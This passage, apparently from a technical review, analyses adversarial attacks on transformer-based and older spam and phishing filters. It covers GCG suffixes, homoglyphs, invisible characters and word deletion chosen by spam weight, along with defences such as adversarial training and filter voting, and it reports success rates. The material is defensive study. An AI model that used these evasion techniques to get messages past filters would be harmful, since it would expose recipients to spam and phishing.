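Filters trained against attacks of at most 64 iterations also became more robust to attacks of 128 iterations, at a similar rate for every model size. In their early experiments, Howe and colleagues trained filters against 10 iterations and tested them with 30. The attack's success rate on the smaller filters fell below 30% within ten rounds of training.

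Training on random suffixes was much less useful against GCG. The early experiments suggested that it helped only larger models, perhaps because they could learn a general rule about suspicious endings. In later experiments, the effect was weak and greater for smaller models. GCG's success rate fell below 50% on only one of the spam and film-review models trained this way. Howe and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because random suffixes are a different kind of attack or simply a weaker one. Either way, random suffixes take less compute than GCG but are a poor substitute for it in training.

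Another possible defence is to block messages that contain improbable text. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity over ten-token windows in 21 examples, drawn from email and chatbot replies, before and after a BEAST attack. The attack raised the highest window value in only 2 examples and the average in 9. Perplexity also varied so much among unaltered texts that any threshold would either miss many attacks or block many legitimate messages. GCG's gibberish might stand out more, but ordinary email also contains many odd strings.

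### The cost to attacker and defender

Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a small fixed success rate on a single email, 5% in the 2024 version and 2% in the 2025 version. They plotted this against the compute used for adversarial training, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A slope of 1 means that if the defender uses ten times as much compute, the attacker also needs ten times as much to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 0.7, the attacker needs only about five times as much.

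The 2024 version reports a slope of roughly 1 for the smaller spam filters and possibly less for the larger ones, which would favour the attacker. The 2025 abstract concludes that attackers gain ground against every model studied, but that larger models "might give defense the advantage in the long run". The two versions disagree about whether size helps the defender. The largest filters were trained for only five rounds, so their slopes are estimated from few points, and extrapolating them far beyond the experiments is risky.

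The slope also doesn't show that the defender starts out using far more compute than the attacker. Gleave said that the defender has to spend orders of magnitude more. In one of the paper's comparisons, adversarial training took 0.5% of pretraining compute. By the formulas above, 128 iterations of GCG on a 500-token input take about 0.0009%, so the defender used more than 500 times as much compute as an attacker would use on one email.

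That ratio can be misleading in either direction for spam. The defender trains the filter once and then uses it on all incoming mail, while the attacker has to run the attack again for each new message. But a spammer may send one message to millions of people, and if they all use the same filter, one successful suffix could work for the whole campaign until the defender retrains it.

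## Training a phishing filter on perturbed word vectors

Howe and colleagues had to search for a harmful suffix before they could train their filters on an attacked email, and even a short search ran the filter on about a thousand trial texts. A developer can avoid that search by applying FGSM or PGD to the word vectors and training on the result. This takes only one or a few gradient steps, and the developer doesn't have to turn the altered vectors back into text. For a spam filter, this shortcut is worthwhile only if training it to resist small changes to vectors also helps against changed words and characters.

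### The inner step and the outer step

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training messages, of

the largest L(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches within the budget for a change δ that raises the loss. The outer step holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. The weights change after each outer step, so each new perturbation targets the current filter.

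In the two-word filter from the earlier sections, an L2 attack with ρ = 0.5 lowers the logit of "prize today" from 1.5 to 0.38. If the developer makes one weight update on the perturbed vectors, with a learning rate of 1 and the word vectors held fixed, the logit under a fresh attack is 1.33, compared with 0.84 after an ordinary update on the unaltered message. Both updates work mostly by raising the message's spam logit before the attack, because this example has no ham to counteract the increase. In full training, perturbed ham pushes the weights the other way, so the filter also has to become less sensitive to perturbations.

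By the dual-norm rule given earlier, the worst loss within a small budget is about L(x) + ρ · ‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit and L(x) + ε · ‖g‖₁ under an L-infinity limit. Training on perturbed vectors therefore penalizes the slopes of the loss, which flattens the loss around each training message. The penalty has little direct effect at distances much greater than ρ, where other words usually are. In "prize today", for example, the nearest replacement for "prize" is "award", at a distance of 0.45.

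### Better accuracy on unaltered text

Miyato and colleagues used a single L2 step for the inner problem, with one limit on the perturbation's length across the whole text. They first rescaled the embeddings so that each coordinate had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training text, so that training couldn't make the perturbations harmless by enlarging the embeddings. A limit of 5.0 worked well on IMDB film reviews, which average 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each coordinate by about 0.02, or 2% of a standard deviation.

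They also tried virtual adversarial training, which looks for the change that most alters the model's own prediction. It needs no labels, so a mail service could run it on the large volume of mail that nobody has sorted. The table gives error rates on unaltered test texts.

| Training | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% | 17.9% | 0.90% |
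| Random changes of similar size | 7.20% | not reported | 0.85% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 16.8% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 19.1% | 0.76% |

On IMDB, adversarial training reduced errors by about a sixth, while random changes to the same labelled reviews hardly reduced them, so the direction of the perturbation evidently matters. Virtual adversarial training made the classifier worse on Rotten Tomatoes, which had 9,596 short labelled texts and nearly eight million unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on the labelled ones.

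They also measured the loss on perturbed test reviews during training. The model trained adversarially on labelled reviews eventually overfitted even at resisting perturbations, so a filter that withstands attacks on its training mail may not withstand them on new mail. These experiments did not change any words in the test texts.

### A phishing detector with a budget of 0.01

The detector mentioned earlier for its L2 length of 0.01, published in November 2025, applies the method to phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Its developer fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on a public collection of phishing and legitimate emails, cut to at most 256 tokens. For each batch of 32 emails, the training code computes the ordinary loss, moves the embeddings by 0.01 along the normalised gradient, and computes the loss again. It then minimises

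total loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × perturbed loss

The developer says the factor of 0.5 gives the two losses equal weight, but in this sum the perturbed loss has half the weight of the ordinary one.

In a second technique, the developer altered the text itself, randomly deleting, inserting or replacing about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails. To measure the effect of each technique separately, the developer trained four versions of the detector and tested all of them on the same randomly corrupted emails. The table gives their accuracy.

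| Training | No corruption | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Perturbed vectors | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted characters | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Training on perturbed vectors helped a little without reducing accuracy on clean email, but training on corrupted characters helped far more. At 20% corruption, training on perturbed vectors raised accuracy by 6 points, and training on corrupted characters raised it by 37. The comparison favours training on corrupted characters because the test used the same kinds of edits, but a spammer can make those edits too.

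Random corruption is a weak attack because it doesn't target the words the filter relies on, whereas a spammer with any feedback would. But 20% corruption is also harsh, since it leaves only about a quarter of six-letter words intact (0.8⁶ = 0.26), and few people would trust an email from a bank written that way. The accuracy figures pool phishing and legitimate email, so they don't show how much phishing would get through.

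The other robustness tests were smaller or less specific. The developer altered one phishing email by hand in two ways, with changes such as "acc0unt" and "reslt", and the ordinary detector and the one with both techniques still caught it with at least 96% confidence. Another test used 39,154 emails from the CEAS 2008 collection, most of them spam or ham rather than phishing. At 20% corruption, accuracy was 67.6% for the ordinary model and 95.7% for the one with both techniques. Both models seem to have been trained on 70% of the CEAS emails first, although the developer calls this a cross-domain test. The test also compared only two of the four versions, so it doesn't separate the effect of perturbed vectors from that of corrupted characters.

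The developer didn't test any version against FGSM, PGD or a search for damaging words, so the experiments don't show whether training with a budget of 0.01 protects the detector even against vector changes of that size.

### How small the budget is

If the limit of 0.01 applies to a whole message of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, the average change is about 0.00004 per number. In BERT-tiny, the closest pair of tokens differed by 0.030 in L-infinity distance, so no L2 change smaller than 0.015 could move a token closer to another token than to its original position. If DistilBERT's embeddings are spaced similarly, a perturbation of 0.01 can't move a token halfway to another, even if the entire change is applied to one token.

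The budget may be even smaller. The published formula applies a single gradient and a single norm, computed "for each training batch", to "the token embedding matrix", which could mean the embeddings of one email, those of the whole batch, or the lookup table. If the norm covers 32 emails of 100 tokens, the average change falls to about 0.000006 per coordinate. If the code perturbs the lookup table, "account" moves in the same direction wherever it occurs in the batch, so the change can't be adapted to each email. Anyone reusing the value 0.01 would first have to check the code to see which embeddings it perturbs and what the norm covers.

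With such a small budget, the linear approximation should be accurate, and the total loss becomes roughly

1.5 × ordinary loss + 0.005 × ‖g‖₂

The penalty on the slopes is small unless the gradient is large, so the 6-point gain at 20% corruption is somewhat surprising, and the perturbation may not account for all of it. If dropout is on, the second pass through the network also uses a new dropout pattern, so the detector trains on each email twice with different units switched off. The developer used one random seed for all runs, and another seed might give a different gap. Comparing against random perturbations of the same length, as Miyato and colleagues did, would show how much the perturbation's direction contributes.

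Cohen and colleagues' experiment on bank customers' questions suggests that a larger perturbation limit is worth trying. Their L2 training raised accuracy twice as much with a limit of 1 as with a limit of 0.01, though they measured accuracy on unaltered text and used a different training set-up.

### More steps, or a different norm

A single step can miss the most harmful change, for the reasons that make PGD stronger than FGSM. Ordinary PGD training needs several passes through the network for each weight update, which is expensive for a large language model. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found a way to get more out of those passes:

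1. Start from a small random change to the message's word embeddings, leaving the position vectors alone.
2. Run the model forward and backward. The backward pass gives the gradient for the embeddings and, at almost no extra cost, the gradient for the weights.
3. Save the weight gradient, then move the embeddings one step and project the change back into the L2 budget.
4. After K steps, update the weights once with the average of the saved gradients.

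PGD training uses only the last perturbation to update the weights. FreeLB uses the perturbations from all K steps, so the model also learns from smaller changes. It keeps the same dropout pattern throughout, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, median accuracy over five runs was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing dropout patterns, and 88.1% with FreeLB and a fixed pattern. The runs varied by more than a point, so the gain from fixing the pattern could be partly chance.

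*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) takes one step under an L-infinity limit of ε = 0.00001. Like virtual adversarial training, it penalises any change in the model's prediction, whatever the correct label. The step divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by 0.001, a hundred times the limit, before clipping. Nearly every coordinate whose slope is more than about 2% of the largest therefore ends at the limit, much as it would under FGSM. In a 100-token message, the limit allows an L2 length of 0.0028, a little over a quarter of the phishing detector's 0.01 if that figure applies to each email.

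Both teams tested RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. MNLI, like RTE, tests whether one sentence follows from another, SST-2 tests sentiment classification on film reviews, and CoLA tests grammar and is scored by a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Training | Limit | MNLI | RTE | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 90.2 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 68.0 |
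| PGD, several steps | L2 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 69.7 |
| FreeLB, several steps | L2 | 90.6 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 71.1 |
| SMART, one step | L-infinity | 91.1 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 70.6 |

The one-step method scored higher on three of the four tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm or the number of steps, because SMART also discourages weight updates that change the model's predictions too much. When Jiang and colleagues tested the two techniques on a BERT model, RTE accuracy was 63.5% with neither, 70.8% with only the limit on updates, 71.2% with only the perturbations, and 71.2% with both. The limit on updates was therefore enough for nearly all the gain on that task. The perturbations contributed more on MNLI, where removing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing the limit on updates lowered it by 0.2.

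On SST-2, the task closest to spam filtering in the table, every method gained less than a point. A spam filter that already labels 98% of email correctly also has little room to improve on clean text, so the extra passes would be worthwhile only if they protected it against attacks.

### Does the training make a model flatter?

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness to changes in the word vectors. They chose a small radius around each text, ran PGD for 2,000 steps within it, and recorded the largest rise in the loss. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.0006 for the ordinary model, 0.0128 for the PGD-trained model and 0.0001 for the FreeLB model. By this measure, PGD training made the model about 20 times more sensitive than ordinary training did.

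Raw losses are misleading here because the slope of the loss depends on the model's confidence. Before the attack, the PGD-trained model had a median loss of 0.0436, compared with 0.0005 for the ordinary model. When a two-class model is confident, its loss is about e^(−z), where z is the logit in favour of the correct label, so a rise from L to L + Δ means the logit fell by about log((L + Δ) / L). The following table lists rough estimates of this fall, calculated from the published medians. MRPC is a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

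| Approximate fall in the logit | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| CoLA | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MRPC | 1.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

On this scale, both kinds of training made the models less sensitive on all three tasks, and neither was clearly better. Typical logits started between about 3 and 8, so drops of this size would not change a typical classification. The measurement supports the claim that training makes a model's output vary less near its inputs, but it does not show how often attacks on vectors or text succeed.

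### From vectors to words

An embedding adversary with a small budget can't make the large changes that text edits produce. Replacing "prize" with "meeting" moves one vector by 2.5, 250 times the phishing detector's budget. Changing one letter can also split a word into several tokens, which lengthens the message and shifts everything after it, and no change to a fixed grid of vectors reproduces that. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text because it can make changes that no text can produce, but that would be true only if its changes had no size limit.

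A budget large enough to include word swaps can also include changes that no available text comes close to producing. In "prize today", replacing "today" with "tomorrow" moves the message by 1.13 in L2 and lowers the logit only to 1.26. An L2 budget of 1.13 for the whole message also permits such a change, lowering the logit to −1.04. The filter would have to learn to resist that change too, and might lose accuracy as a result.

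A developer could instead base the permitted region on real words. *S-GBT* (2026) compares defences against word substitution. It lets each word change only to one of its eight nearest neighbours within an L2 distance of 0.5 in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Ten such swaps can produce a combined perturbation of length 1.58, but each vector can move only toward particular words. A training method can use the same lists of neighbours and perturb each vector only toward its permitted substitutes. *S-GBT* tests two adversarial training methods built on GloVe vectors against three attacks that substitute real words. It measures accuracy on 1,000 texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the attack success rate.

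Three experiments compare training on perturbed vectors with training on altered text. Two of them, from HotFlip and TextGrad, appeared in an earlier section. The table gives attack success rates, assuming for TextGrad and the phishing detector that texts misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Perturbed vectors | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip on news topics | 98% | 87% | 69% |
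| TextGrad on film reviews | 94% | 89% | 37% |
| Random corruption of 20% of characters, phishing | 44% | 38% | 6% |

Training on perturbed vectors lowered the attacks' success rate by 5 to 11 points, and training on altered text lowered it by 29 to 57. In all three cases, the altered training texts were made with the same method as the attack, which exaggerates the advantage. But training on TextGrad's altered text also worked better against BAE-R, an attack used in neither kind of training. The TextGrad experiment trained on vectors without an L2 limit, so the weak effect there may come from the direction of the gradient steps, which can move vectors into regions with few real words.

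The results on malicious domain names are more favourable. Under either norm, training on attacked embeddings more than halved the share of rounded names that evaded Drichel and colleagues' classifier. These attacks started from vectors, as the training did. Domain names also use only a few dozen distinct characters, so the training perturbations may have resembled real edits more closely than they would in email.

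Adversarial training can also change the embeddings in a way that should help against synonym swaps. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary IMDB model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words fit the same sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" were also closer to it after adversarial or virtual adversarial training, at cosine distances of 0.16 to 0.33, compared with 0.24 to 0.40 under the other methods. If the same happened in a spam filter, "prize" and "award" would have more similar vectors, so swapping them would change the score less. Miyato and colleagues didn't test this with an attack.

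SMART also improved results on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. It raised the test score of a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI alone from 51.9% to 56.9%. But the writers hadn't targeted the SMART model, and it had trained on similar examples, so the gain is better evidence of accuracy on difficult text than of resistance to an attacker.

For the phishing detector, perturbed vectors worked best as a supplement to training on corrupted characters. Adding them reduced the success rate of 20% corruption from about 6.4% to 5.0%, but required a second pass through the network for every batch.

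## Text edits against trained and deployed spam filters

A spammer usually can't get the gradients of a filter running on someone else's phone or mail server, and can only edit the message. Salman and colleagues recreated that situation by sending altered spam to phones running commercial filtering apps. They also tested the same kinds of edits on filters published by researchers and on filters they had trained themselves.

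### Edits that survive delivery

The edits fall into two groups. Visible edits change a word's spelling or replace the whole word with a related one. The spelling edits add a space inside the word, insert or delete a letter, swap letters, or replace a letter with a similar-looking symbol. Salman and colleagues applied visible edits only to 500 words common in spam, and their spelling edits changed at most one character per word. They left links, email addresses and phone numbers alone so that a recipient could still respond to the offer.

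The second group of edits changes the text's character codes but leaves its appearance almost the same. One edit inserts invisible characters. Another replaces letters with homoglyphs, which are letters from other alphabets that look like the originals.

Salman and colleagues tested whether a phone or network would clean up unusual character codes before a message arrived. They sent ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its successor, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact. A third edit, which reverses the displayed order of characters, broke while the sender's phone was composing the message, so a spammer couldn't have delivered it this way, even though it lowers accuracy in laboratory tests. The test used one SIM card in one country, and other operators may treat such messages differently.

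Salman and colleagues limited the spelling edits to one character per word but report no such limit for invisible characters and homoglyphs. A larger drop in detection under homoglyphs could therefore be partly due to a larger number of changes.

### Messaging apps and online services

Most of the commercial products performed poorly even on unedited messages. The messages came from a collection of about 67,000 texts sent between 2012 and 2024. Mezo, VeroSMS and SMS Shield are messaging apps, and the other three are online services that score any text a customer submits.

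| Product | Spam caught | Ham wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| Spam Hunter | 14.6% | 7.9% |

The services are designed for email or general text, which may explain some of their errors on text messages. Plino catches most spam only because it flags most messages of any kind. (The paper's discussion quotes much lower error rates, such as 44.5% missed spam for Spam Hunter instead of 85.4%. For each service, the two rates quoted there add up to its overall error rate, so they are apparently shares of all messages, not of spam and ham separately.)

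Salman and colleagues report results on edited spam for the apps but not for the online services. The table gives the share of spam that each app caught.

| App | Unedited | Space in a word | Other visible edits | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 59.4–72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 58.3–72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 60.4–69.8% | 45.2% | 42.7% |

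Assuming that spam an app missed before the edit was still missed afterward, homoglyphs had an attack success rate of 54% against Mezo, 49% against VeroSMS and 46% against SMS Shield. Mezo was clearly the best app on unedited spam, but it caught less spam than the other two when a word contained an extra space. A user who chose an app by its accuracy on ordinary messages would not have had the most protection against that edit.

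These rates probably understate what a persistent spammer could do. Salman and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit messages and observe the verdicts, but their results suggest they didn't tailor the edits to each filter. One published filter, built on BERT-tiny, caught 78.3% of the unedited spam and 89.0% of the same messages with extra letters. An attacker testing edits against that filter could have kept the original message whenever an edit made it easier to detect. Salman and colleagues also report results for each type of edit separately, but a spammer could try several on the same message and send whichever version passed.

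### BERT, LSTM, fastText and older classifiers

Salman and colleagues trained seven filters of their own on 57,018 messages from the same collection. Their BERT is a small, four-layer version, and fastText is a fast classifier that averages word vectors. The SVM, random forest and LightGBM use TF-IDF weights, and the last two combine many decision trees. The table again shows the share of spam caught.

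| Filter | Unedited | Space in a word | Other visible edits | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 95.2–97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7–73.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 49.7% | 72.7–76.8% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Convolutional | 85.5% | 35.9% | 40.1–42.6% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| SVM | 76.8% | 12.5% | 10.5–18.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
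| LightGBM | 62.8% | 9.9% | 8.9–9.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Random forest | 61.7% | 12.8% | 12.0–13.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Each edit caused the three filters that use TF-IDF weights to miss more than three quarters of the spam they had caught before. As with "vi@gra", a word that the filter no longer recognises adds nothing to the score. Five of the seven filters caught exactly the same share of spam with invisible characters as with homoglyphs. We would expect this if both edits turned the affected words into unknown ones, because the filter would then receive nearly the same input.

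An unknown word doesn't always help the spammer. The LSTM and the convolutional network use the same vocabulary size and the same marker for unknown words, yet the LSTM caught 72% of the spam with homoglyphs and the convolutional network caught 32%. The LSTM may have learned that unknown words are a sign of spam. That would also fit its 2.9% false-positive rate on unedited messages, the highest of the seven.

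BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, so a misspelled word still contains some familiar fragments. It also withstood invisible characters, probably because its tokenizer removes many of them before looking up tokens. A published filter built on RoBERTa, whose tokenizer encodes every character, fell from 99.7% to 17.6% under the same edit. Homoglyphs defeated both models because they are real letters from another alphabet, so the tokenizers keep them and the fragments no longer match the English word.

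The type of network is only part of the explanation. Salman and colleagues downloaded 33 published filters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, got 11 of them to run, and tested the seven most accurate on edited spam. One that uses DistilBERT caught 97.7% of unedited spam but only 65.8% when words contained an extra space, a much larger drop than their own BERT's. They had trained their BERT on a large, fairly recent collection that probably includes spam with deliberate misspellings. This BERT also caught 910 of 913 phishing texts from a separate collection published in 2024, although nobody had edited those to evade it.

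The spam sample used in these experiments may not represent spam in general. Salman and colleagues say they drew 300 spam messages at random from their test set, but the percentages for their own filters fit a sample of 392. The SVM caught 90.5% of the spam in the full test set but 76.8% of the sample before editing, while the RoBERTa filter caught 68.2% of the full set and 99.7% of the sample. Random sampling can't plausibly produce differences that large. The drop in detection from unedited to edited spam within the sample is still informative.

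### A filter that no edit fooled

Hummel and colleagues got a much more reassuring result with DistilBERT, which they fine-tuned on the SMS Spam Collection. The model correctly labelled 98.75% of 558 test messages, catching 66 of the 71 spam messages and wrongly flagging two of the 487 ham messages. The researchers then took a few spam messages and, in a fixed order, replaced some characters with similar-looking ones, added spaces and appended a short polite phrase. The model still labelled all the edited messages as spam.

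This is weak evidence that the filter is robust. With so few messages, an attack could fail every time by chance. One that works on 45% of messages has a 5% chance of failing on five in a row. Hummel and colleagues also chose the edits in advance and never used the filter's response to improve them. The polite phrase is one of an enormous number of possible suffixes, and Howe and colleagues had to search through many to find ones that worked. Hummel and colleagues describe the experiment as a limited test of sensitivity and recommend one with more messages and a count of changed labels.

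One of Hummel and colleagues' messages was spam that the filter had missed, with a spam probability close to 0. Replacing characters raised the probability to nearly 1, perhaps because odd spelling is a sign of spam. When they added a step that normalises the text before classification, the probability stayed near 0 and the filter missed the message again. Normalising can undo a spammer's disguise, but it can also remove evidence of the attempt.

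### Choosing which words to edit

A spammer who knows which words a filter relies on can focus edits on those words. Hotoğlu and colleagues compared three ways of finding them. In the most effective, they gave each word to their LSTM filter on its own and recorded the spam probability, which they call the word's spam weight. This takes only one query per word. In the second, they replaced each word in an email with an unknown token and measured the effect on the loss. In the third, they used the attention weights of a filter with an attention layer.

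When Hotoğlu and colleagues deleted words chosen by spam weight, the LSTM's accuracy on the Enron emails fell from 98.6% to 65.3%. When they chose words by either of the other methods, accuracy stayed above 96%. Scoring by spam weight took less than a minute, while replacing the words one at a time took hours.

They applied the attacks to six neural filters. The word and character attacks altered 3% of the words in the corpus, chosen by spam weight, and the character attacks changed 30% of the characters in each chosen word. The last column shows accuracy on 1,000 emails written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam. "Dense" is a plain network of fully connected layers.

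| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Synonyms | Letters swapped | Characters inserted | Generated emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 65.3% | 96.3% | 85.1% | 64.4% | 45.6% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 79.6% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 79.4% | 32.2% |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 77.6% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 77.1% | 39.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 80.5% | 97.4% | 89.8% | 79.9% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 39.6% |
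| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 72.7% | 63.7% | 71.0% |

Deletion lowered the LSTM's score the most, as expected, because the spam weights came from that model. The other filters still lost 11 to 21 points, so deleting words that one filter weights toward spam also works against others.

For the first five filters, inserting characters had almost the same effect as deleting the word. Hotoğlu and colleagues suggest that insertion works by changing a word's length and making it resemble other words. A simpler explanation is that these filters look up whole words and skip any outside their vocabulary, so a badly misspelled word has the same effect as a missing one. Against DistilBERT, inserting characters did far more damage than deleting the word, presumably because DistilBERT splits the misspelled word into pieces and processes those instead of skipping it.

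Replacing words with synonyms had little effect in the tests by Hotoğlu and colleagues, unlike in those by Kuleshov and colleagues, who searched for the most damaging synonym at each step. Hotoğlu and colleagues didn't search this way, and many of the chosen words had no synonym to swap in.

Accuracy understates how much spam got through. The column headings in the paper's result tables don't match its definitions, but its discussion indicates which errors are spam passed as ham. On that reading, deleting words let through 72% of the spam that the LSTM had previously caught. In the same test, the number of ham emails it misclassified fell from 58 to 4, which slightly offset the drop in overall accuracy.

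The deletions may also have removed the offer. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can change many words in an email and that it is hard to verify whether the result is still spam. They found broadly similar results on the SpamAssassin emails, where the transformer and DistilBERT resisted the attacks better. On TREC 2007 they altered only 0.3% of the words, and the attacks were less successful.

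### One extra sentence

Adding a sentence leaves the original offer in place. Hotoğlu and colleagues inserted ham sentences into spam and spam sentences into ham, again choosing them by spam weight. The table gives the attack success rate for each, assuming that emails the filter misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. (Some rows in the paper's table are evidently in the wrong place, so the figures for the convolutional network, and one for the LSTM with attention, come from the test that combined both insertions.)

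| Filter | Spam that passes as ham | Ham that the filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| Dense | 17.4% | 58.5% |
| Convolutional | 2.0% | 78.2% |
| LSTM with attention | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| Transformer | 2.6% | 84.2% |
| DistilBERT | 11.6% | 45.2% |

When Hotoğlu and colleagues combined both insertions, the transformer's accuracy fell to 53.7%, little better than guessing. Almost all of the errors were legitimate messages flagged as spam, and only 2.6% of the spam it had caught before the attack got through. The transformer had the lowest accuracy of the six filters across spam and legitimate messages together, but the dense network let through the largest share of spam.

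Five of the six filters did worse than a coin toss on the generated emails, and the LSTM gave 900 of the 1,000 emails the same label. Nobody wrote these emails to get past a particular filter, and there was no earlier version that the filter had caught, although Hotoğlu and colleagues call this a paragraph-level attack. The filters were trained on Enron-era mail, and the generated emails were written in a style new to them. The published counts also don't show whether most of the errors were missed spam or flagged ham. The test is good evidence that filters trained on old mail can fail on new mail, but it doesn't give an attack success rate.

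### Training on some edits and facing others

Developers can train a filter on edited spam, as the phishing detector's developer did with corrupted characters. Salman and colleagues took 10% of their training spam, applied all the edits, including the undeliverable one, and retrained BERT on the enlarged set. They write in one passage that this spam came from the test set, which would inflate the results, but in a later, more detailed account they write that it came from the training set. After retraining, detection of spam with homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 99.5%, and detection was at least 98.7% for every visible edit, but the share of ham wrongly flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

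A spammer may use an edit that the developer never thought of. To test how a filter handles unfamiliar edits, Salman and colleagues trained another copy of BERT on only two types of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the rest.

| Edit | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two edits | Trained on all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (seen by both) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
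| Space in a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Related word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the protection transfers almost completely to similar edits but only weakly to edits of the character codes. A fifth of the spam with homoglyphs still got past a filter trained against other edits.

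But the figures support the conclusion about transfer less clearly than they appear to, because the ordinary BERT already caught at least 94% of spam with visible edits and had little room to improve. Training on two edits gave about two thirds of the improvement on homoglyphs that training on all the edits gave, but only half of the improvement on extra spaces. The filter may still be weak against homoglyphs partly because it did so badly on them before this training. Testing the less robust convolutional network or SVM would show more clearly how well training on one visible edit protects against another.

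### Letting several filters vote

An edit that fools one filter may not fool another that splits text differently. Salman and colleagues therefore combined several filters under three rules. A message counts as spam if any filter flags it, if more than half do, or only if all do. (They call the first the minority rule.)

Their preferred combination is fastText, the LSTM and the BERT trained on two edits. The table shows how much spam it caught.

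| Rule | Unedited | Space in a word | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter | 99.7% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| More than half | 99.2% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 48.6% |
| All filters | 92.3% | 45.7% | 29.8% | 20.6% |

Under the first rule, the spammer has to get the same text past all three filters. This raised homoglyph detection from 79.7% with the BERT filter alone to 88.6%. Under the other two rules, the weaker filters can override BERT's classification, and the combination did worse than BERT alone.

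The cost of the first rule is that any one filter can block a legitimate message. The combination wrongly flagged 2.94% of ham, compared with 0.82% for the single BERT trained on all the edits. That difference matters more when spam is rare. Salman and colleagues calculate precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, as

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR is the share of spam caught, FPR is the share of ham wrongly flagged and π is the share of all messages that are spam. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are spam. The single BERT would catch about 493 of them and block 78 legitimate messages, for a precision of 86%. The three filters together would catch about 497 and block 279, for a precision of 64%. The extra 201 blocked messages would buy only four more catches among unedited spam, so the vote is worth its cost only if spammers often use edits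 that the developer didn't train for.

Larger combinations wrongly flagged even more ham. With the three most accurate published filters, the first rule caught 45.2% of spam with homoglyphs and wrongly flagged 0.82% of ham. With the five most accurate, it caught 81.9% but flagged 13.8% of ham. One of those five flags 13.0% of ham by itself, so much of the apparent gain in robustness may come from adding a filter that flags messages too readily.

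Salman and colleagues report that a vote of all seven of their own filters wrongly flagged 11.4% of ham. This can't be right if the filters and test messages were the same as before. A combination under the first rule can't flag more ham than its members flag in total, and the seven separate rates add up to only 6.4%. The figure for three filters, 2.86%, doesn't exceed the sum of their separate rates.

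Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for different traffic. For bank alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, they suggest one of the stricter rules or the smallest combination. The stricter rules protect legitimate messages but lose most of the robustness that was the reason for combining filters. The experiments didn't test edits designed to fool all the combined filters at once, an attack that Drichel and colleagues tried on combined classifiers of domain names.

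### Changing the page or changing its features

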